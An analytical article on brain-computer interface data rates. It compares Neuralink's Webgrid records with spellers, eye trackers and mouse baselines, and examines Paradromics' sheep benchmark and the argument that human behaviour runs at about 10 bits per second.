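The 2024 claim had to be limited to cursor control because six years earlier, Masaki Nakanishi and colleagues had reported a speller that needed no surgery and averaged 325 bits a minute, or about 5.4 per second. Its users looked at one of 40 characters on a screen, each flickering in its own pattern, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm from the visual part of the brain. That rate is equivalent to slightly more than one error-free choice among 40 characters every second.

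Arbaugh's first-session score was lower than the speller's. Neuralink overtook the speller only when he reached 8.0 bits per second, and the two scores are still hard to compare. The speller's score comes from Wolpaw's formula, and its users were able-bodied volunteers who could direct their gaze freely. They also chose from a fixed set of 40 options, whereas a cursor can go anywhere on the screen.

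Non-invasive systems score much lower when they have to control a cursor. One that let users steer by visually tracking a moving pattern scored 0.55 bits per second, a tenth of the speller's rate. That score came from a formula based on Fitts's law, so the comparison is only rough.

For a comparison limited to patients, Pandarinath and colleagues surveyed scalp-electrode spellers that people with motor impairments had used. Most relied on the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after an awaited item flashes. The reported information transfer rates ran from 0.01 to 0.60 bits per second. T5's 4.16 was far higher, so the paper claimed a record "for a person with motor impairment".

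The most direct comparison with a non-invasive method comes from T15, who did the same grid task with an eye tracker. On the 6 by 6 board he scored 2.59 bits per second with the eye tracker and 1.67 with his implant, but on the 14 by 14 board he scored 0.80 with the eye tracker and 2.90 with the implant. The cells on the larger board were about two centimetres wide, and he made only about six net selections a minute there with the eye tracker, compared with 30 on the smaller board. Someone choosing among a few large buttons might therefore do better with an eye tracker, which requires no surgery, while someone trying to use ordinary desktop software would want the implant. Alex also did better with his implant, and within hours he had beaten the best Webgrid score he could get with any other assistive device.

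By October 2026, according to Antipov, Neuralink was calling 11.32 bits per second a record for brain-computer interfaces in general, though laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. The claim puts that figure ahead of the visual speller too. Paradromics, a rival implant maker, advertises more than 200 bits per second, but its figure measures the information its device collects rather than the targets a person selects.

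### The comparison with a mouse

Neuralink has used several versions of its able-bodied baseline. In May 2024 the baseline was the score of the company's own engineers, about 10 bits per second with a mouse. A few months later, Chapman described 10 as the median for Neuralink employees. By January 2026, according to Tesla North, the baseline had become a range of 8 to 10 for able-bodied people, and several participants had exceeded it. They can't have exceeded it by much, since the company's record was still no higher than 10.39 when the October results arrived.

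Neuralink said the new record of 11.32 bits per second was better than most able-bodied people could do. Jin's headline omitted "most" and described the record as faster than healthy people.

None of these accounts gives the number of people measured, how long they had practised or which settings they used. If 10 is the employees' median on the same settings, P15 beat at least half of them. Because Neuralink treats Webgrid as a competition, its employees are also likely to be better at it than the public, so the company's claim about most people is probably true.

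The comparison is still between one person's best round and other people's typical performance. P15 is the top scorer in a group whose members use their implants every day and may play Webgrid for hours, while most mouse users have never seen the game. Chapman, who has practised it a great deal, holds the company's mouse record at 17.1 bits per second, about one and a half times P15's score. To prepare, he sits on the floor late at night and moves the mouse with only his fingers.

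Chapman set that record because he didn't want the team to aim for the median. He thinks the implant should let a user beat everyone at the company, and by that standard P15 is about two-thirds of the way there. A fairer baseline for the general claim would come from able-bodied volunteers who had practised as long as the participants, with each person's best round counted on the same board.

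## What the score shows about bandwidth

In August 2024, when Arbaugh's record stood at 8.5 bits per second, Musk predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink would soon beat the world record "by orders of magnitude". He said scores would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and in five years might reach a megabit, faster than anyone can type or speak. In the transcript, Musk credits Arbaugh with "a bit per second" and calls that twice the world record. He almost certainly said "eight bits", since eight was about twice the earlier record and one was far below it.

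Musk expected the gains to come from many more electrodes and better signal processing. He said the long-term aim was to "improve the AI human symbiosis" by raising the bandwidth of communication. For an AI that can communicate at terabits per second, he said, communicating with a human at a few bits per second would be like talking to a tree.

People use "bandwidth" for at least four different things, which this forecast treats as a single quantity that grows with the hardware. A Webgrid score measures only one of them.

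### Four quantities called bandwidth

The first quantity, raw electrode data, is everything the electrodes pick up. The second, the data sent by radio, is far smaller because the N1 implant sends only the spikes it detects. The third, which is much smaller again, is the information in that data about a particular thing, such as a sound an animal hears or the direction in which a person wants to move a cursor. Researchers measure it as mutual information, which is how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the sound or the intention. The fourth is what a person achieves in a task.

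The highest reported figure for the third quantity comes from another company's implant in sheep. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues give averages for two animals in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*.

| Quantity | Example | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Raw electrode data | N1 implant, 1,024 electrodes | 205,000,000 |
| Data sent by radio | Limit of Bluetooth Low Energy | 2,000,000 |
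| Information about a stimulus | Paradromics implant, two sheep hearing tones | 202 and 230 |
| Achieved in a task | P15 playing Webgrid | 11.32 |

Within one system, the numbers can't rise from one row to the next, because processing can lose information about what the user wants but can't create any, unless the software already knows the target. P15's score therefore implies that the N1's recordings carried at least 11 bits per second of information about where P15 was aiming. They may have carried far more. For each bit in the score, the electrodes produced about 18 million bits of raw data.

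*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a single neuron in the cortex carries about 10 bits per second. If each of the N1's 1,024 electrodes recorded one such neuron, and no two neurons carried the same information, the recordings would hold about 10,000 bits per second, which is a rough upper estimate. Musk described that rate as vastly faster than any human can communicate, but most of those bits would be unrelated to the user's choices.

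Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, a device used to learn about a system by observing its internal workings. The implant might detect a movement the user prepares and then cancels, a lapse of attention, or a word the user considers and rejects. Such signals can help a decoder predict what comes next. They become communication only when the user selects or confirms them, and a better electrode doesn't speed up that step.

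More electrodes are still useful. Jiang points out that a system may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover even a slow signal reliably, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread over many neurons.

### What the sheep benchmark measures

Paradromics calls its test SONIC, short for Standard for Optimizing Neural Interface Capacity. The company's researchers placed its Connexus implant in the part of the sheep's brain that processes sound and played sequences of short tones at different pitches. A small convolutional network then identified each tone from the activity on 421 channels between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The researchers tested the network on data they had kept out of its training. The score is the mutual information per second between the tones played and the tones decoded.

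The rate peaked with tones of about 10 milliseconds. If tones of that length play without gaps, there are about 100 a second, so 200 bits per second works out to about two bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely pitches apart. A loudspeaker can keep up that pace indefinitely, and the sheep only has to listen, but nobody can form 100 new intentions a second. Perkins and colleagues chose hearing because they wanted a source of information fast enough not to limit the result.

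SONIC therefore measures how much an implant and its decoder can read from a patch of cortex when an external stimulus drives that patch very fast, which makes it a sensible test of hardware. When the researchers left out channels at random, the rate dropped, and the curve was still rising at the full channel count, so more electrodes would probably raise it further. Paradromics warns that this may not hold for every implant, because electrodes in the wrong place add little. It cites Neuralink's finding that the most useful N1 electrodes lie about 1.5 millimetres deep, although the threads sample several millimetres of depth.

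Paradromics claims more in its publicity than the test supports. Its *Think Fast* describes the company's rates as 10 to 20 times those demonstrated in BrainGate or Neuralink trials, but this compares sheep hearing tones with people choosing targets. Elsewhere Paradromics concedes that SONIC results "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications". A fair comparison of the hardware would need an N1 implant in a sheep's auditory cortex, or a person playing Webgrid with a Connexus.

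SONIC's best feature is that it reports a delay with every rate. A decoder can usually improve its accuracy by waiting for more data, so a system can have a high rate and still be too slow to use. The 200-bit result has a delay of 56 milliseconds, of which 45 are spent collecting further activity that helps identify the tone. Measurement, filtering and sorting the data into time bins take the other 11. With a total delay of only 6 milliseconds, the rate was still above 100 bits per second. These delays exclude the roughly 20 milliseconds that the sheep's brain takes to respond to the sound.

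Paradromics illustrates the effect of delay with a Super Mario game, which is fluid with no added delay, clumsy at 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500. The information rate of the controls could be the same in all three cases. The Webgrid score partly reflects delay, because any lag makes each selection take longer and lowers the score. A speech decoder, however, could wait until the end of a sentence, print the whole sentence at once and still achieve a high number of words per minute.

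### Ten bits per second

If the hardware can deliver hundreds of bits per second, the next limit is the person. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the activity. They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

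An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the several bits that counting the keys on the keyboard would give. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when copying random letters.

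Musk has complained that fingers are too slow to communicate through. Zheng and Meister answer with tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, whereas studying should take far less time if the hands were the bottleneck. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

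Their figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a precise ceiling. Their table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects in half-second glimpses. The task closest to Webgrid is the kind of laboratory pointing that Fitts studied, which they put at 10 to 12 bits per second. P15's 11.32 is within that range, and Chapman's 17.1 with a mouse is well above it.

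Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest a telephone instead. Most paralysed people can hear and speak, so they could dictate text and direct a robot with a few words, without surgery. The argument about rates is stronger than this advice. Arbaugh and Alex can both talk, yet Alex scored higher with his implant than with any other assistive device he had. Moving a cursor by voice is awkward even when speech carries more bits per second than the task needs.

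Critics have mostly objected to the claim's scope. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and would be vastly higher with them included. For conscious tasks, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, whom the paper thanks in its acknowledgments, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit on conscious thought.

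Paradromics, which makes implants and promotes them on their data rate, has a commercial reason to object. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* calculates that merely describing a person's posture takes 465 bits per second. The sum takes 14 major joint groups with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465

This assumes that every joint can jump to any position each tenth of a second, regardless of where it was before or what the other joints are doing. Joints actually move smoothly and in coordination, so their movement carries less information at this coarse scale, and the person deliberately chooses only a small part of it. For example, someone reaching for a cup decides to pick it up but leaves the elbow angle to reflexes and habit.

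Paradromics' better argument is that completing a task is different from experiencing it. The company imagines a game in which players throw a basketball left if they see a cat and right if they see a dog. A paralysed player could hear "cat" from a computer, say "left" and have a robot throw the ball. This would convey the one bit needed, but the player wouldn't experience the game. That is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for restoring sight or controlling an arm, but it doesn't support the idea that people have hundreds of bits per second to communicate. In an earlier reply, Paradromics itself used the 465-bit figure to argue that the mind is slower than the body, which undercuts the idea that an implant would free a fast mind from a slow body.

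Jiang is more open to Musk's view. All the measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary interfaces, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist undetected. Jiang doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster, partly because the brain's timing seems tied to the body's. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms stayed much the same, though this is suggestive at best. An implant user who far outscored every practised mouse user on the same board would be better evidence for a faster stream, but P15's score is still a third below Chapman's.

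### Why words don't convert neatly into bits

Speech is the obvious candidate for higher rates, since people talk faster than they point. Neuralink has reported decoding attempted speech at 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. That is a little under half the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister give as a comfortable pace for narration.

Converting 75 words a minute into bits per second requires a decision about how predictable the words are. An improbable word carries many bits and an expected one carries few, so the answer depends on the language model, meaning whatever assigns the probabilities. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites two estimates for ordinary speech that differ by a factor of three: about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. For Neuralink's figure the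 spread is wider still, even before any deduction for errors:

| Assumption | Bits per word | Bits per second at 75 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable English, one bit per character | 5 | 6.3 |
| Sound-level rate of 39, at 160 words a minute | 14.6 | 18 |
| 50,000 equally likely words | 15.6 | 20 |
| Five letters, all 26 equally likely | 23.5 | 29 |

The same decoder scores about half of P15's Webgrid record or two and a half times as much as it, depending on how its output is converted to bits per second. The low figure is the most defensible for ordinary English, because speech decoders typically use a language model to fill in what the brain signal leaves uncertain, and the user shouldn't get credit for words the software could have guessed. But for speech, the word rate, error rate and delay are more informative than any of these conversions.

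The opposite conversion, from bits to words, also fails. At five bits a word, 11.32 bits per second would equal 136 words a minute, faster than the advanced typist. But P15 makes about 66 selections a minute, which would produce 66 letters, or 13 words, on an ordinary on-screen keyboard without word prediction. Larger keys would speed this up, though nowhere near tenfold. The conversion fails because a Webgrid selection counts as ten bits for its precision, most of which typing doesn't require.

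Software can make up some of the difference by offering likely words or actions, so that each selection achieves more. Musk made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he compared memes to data compression, because a few symbols can convey a whole idea to someone who already knows the template. An AI system that predicts a user's requests well could be very useful at 10 bits per second. The gain would come from the software's knowledge of the user and would not raise the Webgrid score.

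### How high could the score go?

Chapman has guessed that the limit for Webgrid is between 20 and 40 bits per second. Simple arithmetic gives a similar limit. Most people need roughly a quarter of a second to notice a new target and respond, so even if moving and clicking took no time, they could make only about four selections a second. On the 35 by 35 board, four selections a second would score 41 bits per second.

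An implant can shorten reaction time a little. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) compared a paralysed participant, who clicked through a brain-computer interface, with 20 able-bodied people. The participant reacted faster than the group in both a simple test and a braking test, though less accurately in the simple one. By Chapman's figures, Neuralink's system responds about 50 milliseconds sooner than a hand would. Taking that off each reaction would raise the ceiling from 41 to about 51 bits per second, still assuming that moving the cursor takes no time.

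A finer board could also raise the score. If every pixel of a 4K display were a separate target, each selection would carry 23 bits, and a player who kept up P15's pace would score about 25 bits per second. To pass 100, the player would have to hit individual pixels more than four times a second.

Neuralink could also change the game to show several targets in advance, so that players could read ahead as typists do. This would remove part of the reaction time from each selection. But the cube and card champions took in only 12 to 18 bits per second, even with all the information in front of them from the start.

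The record shows no sign of the growth that Musk predicted. It has risen by about 14 per cent a year since August 2024. At that pace, and with no ceiling, it would reach 100 bits per second in about 2043. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, when Musk's five years end, the score would have to double every two months from October 2026. P15's selections would then take up half the capacity of the implant's Bluetooth link.
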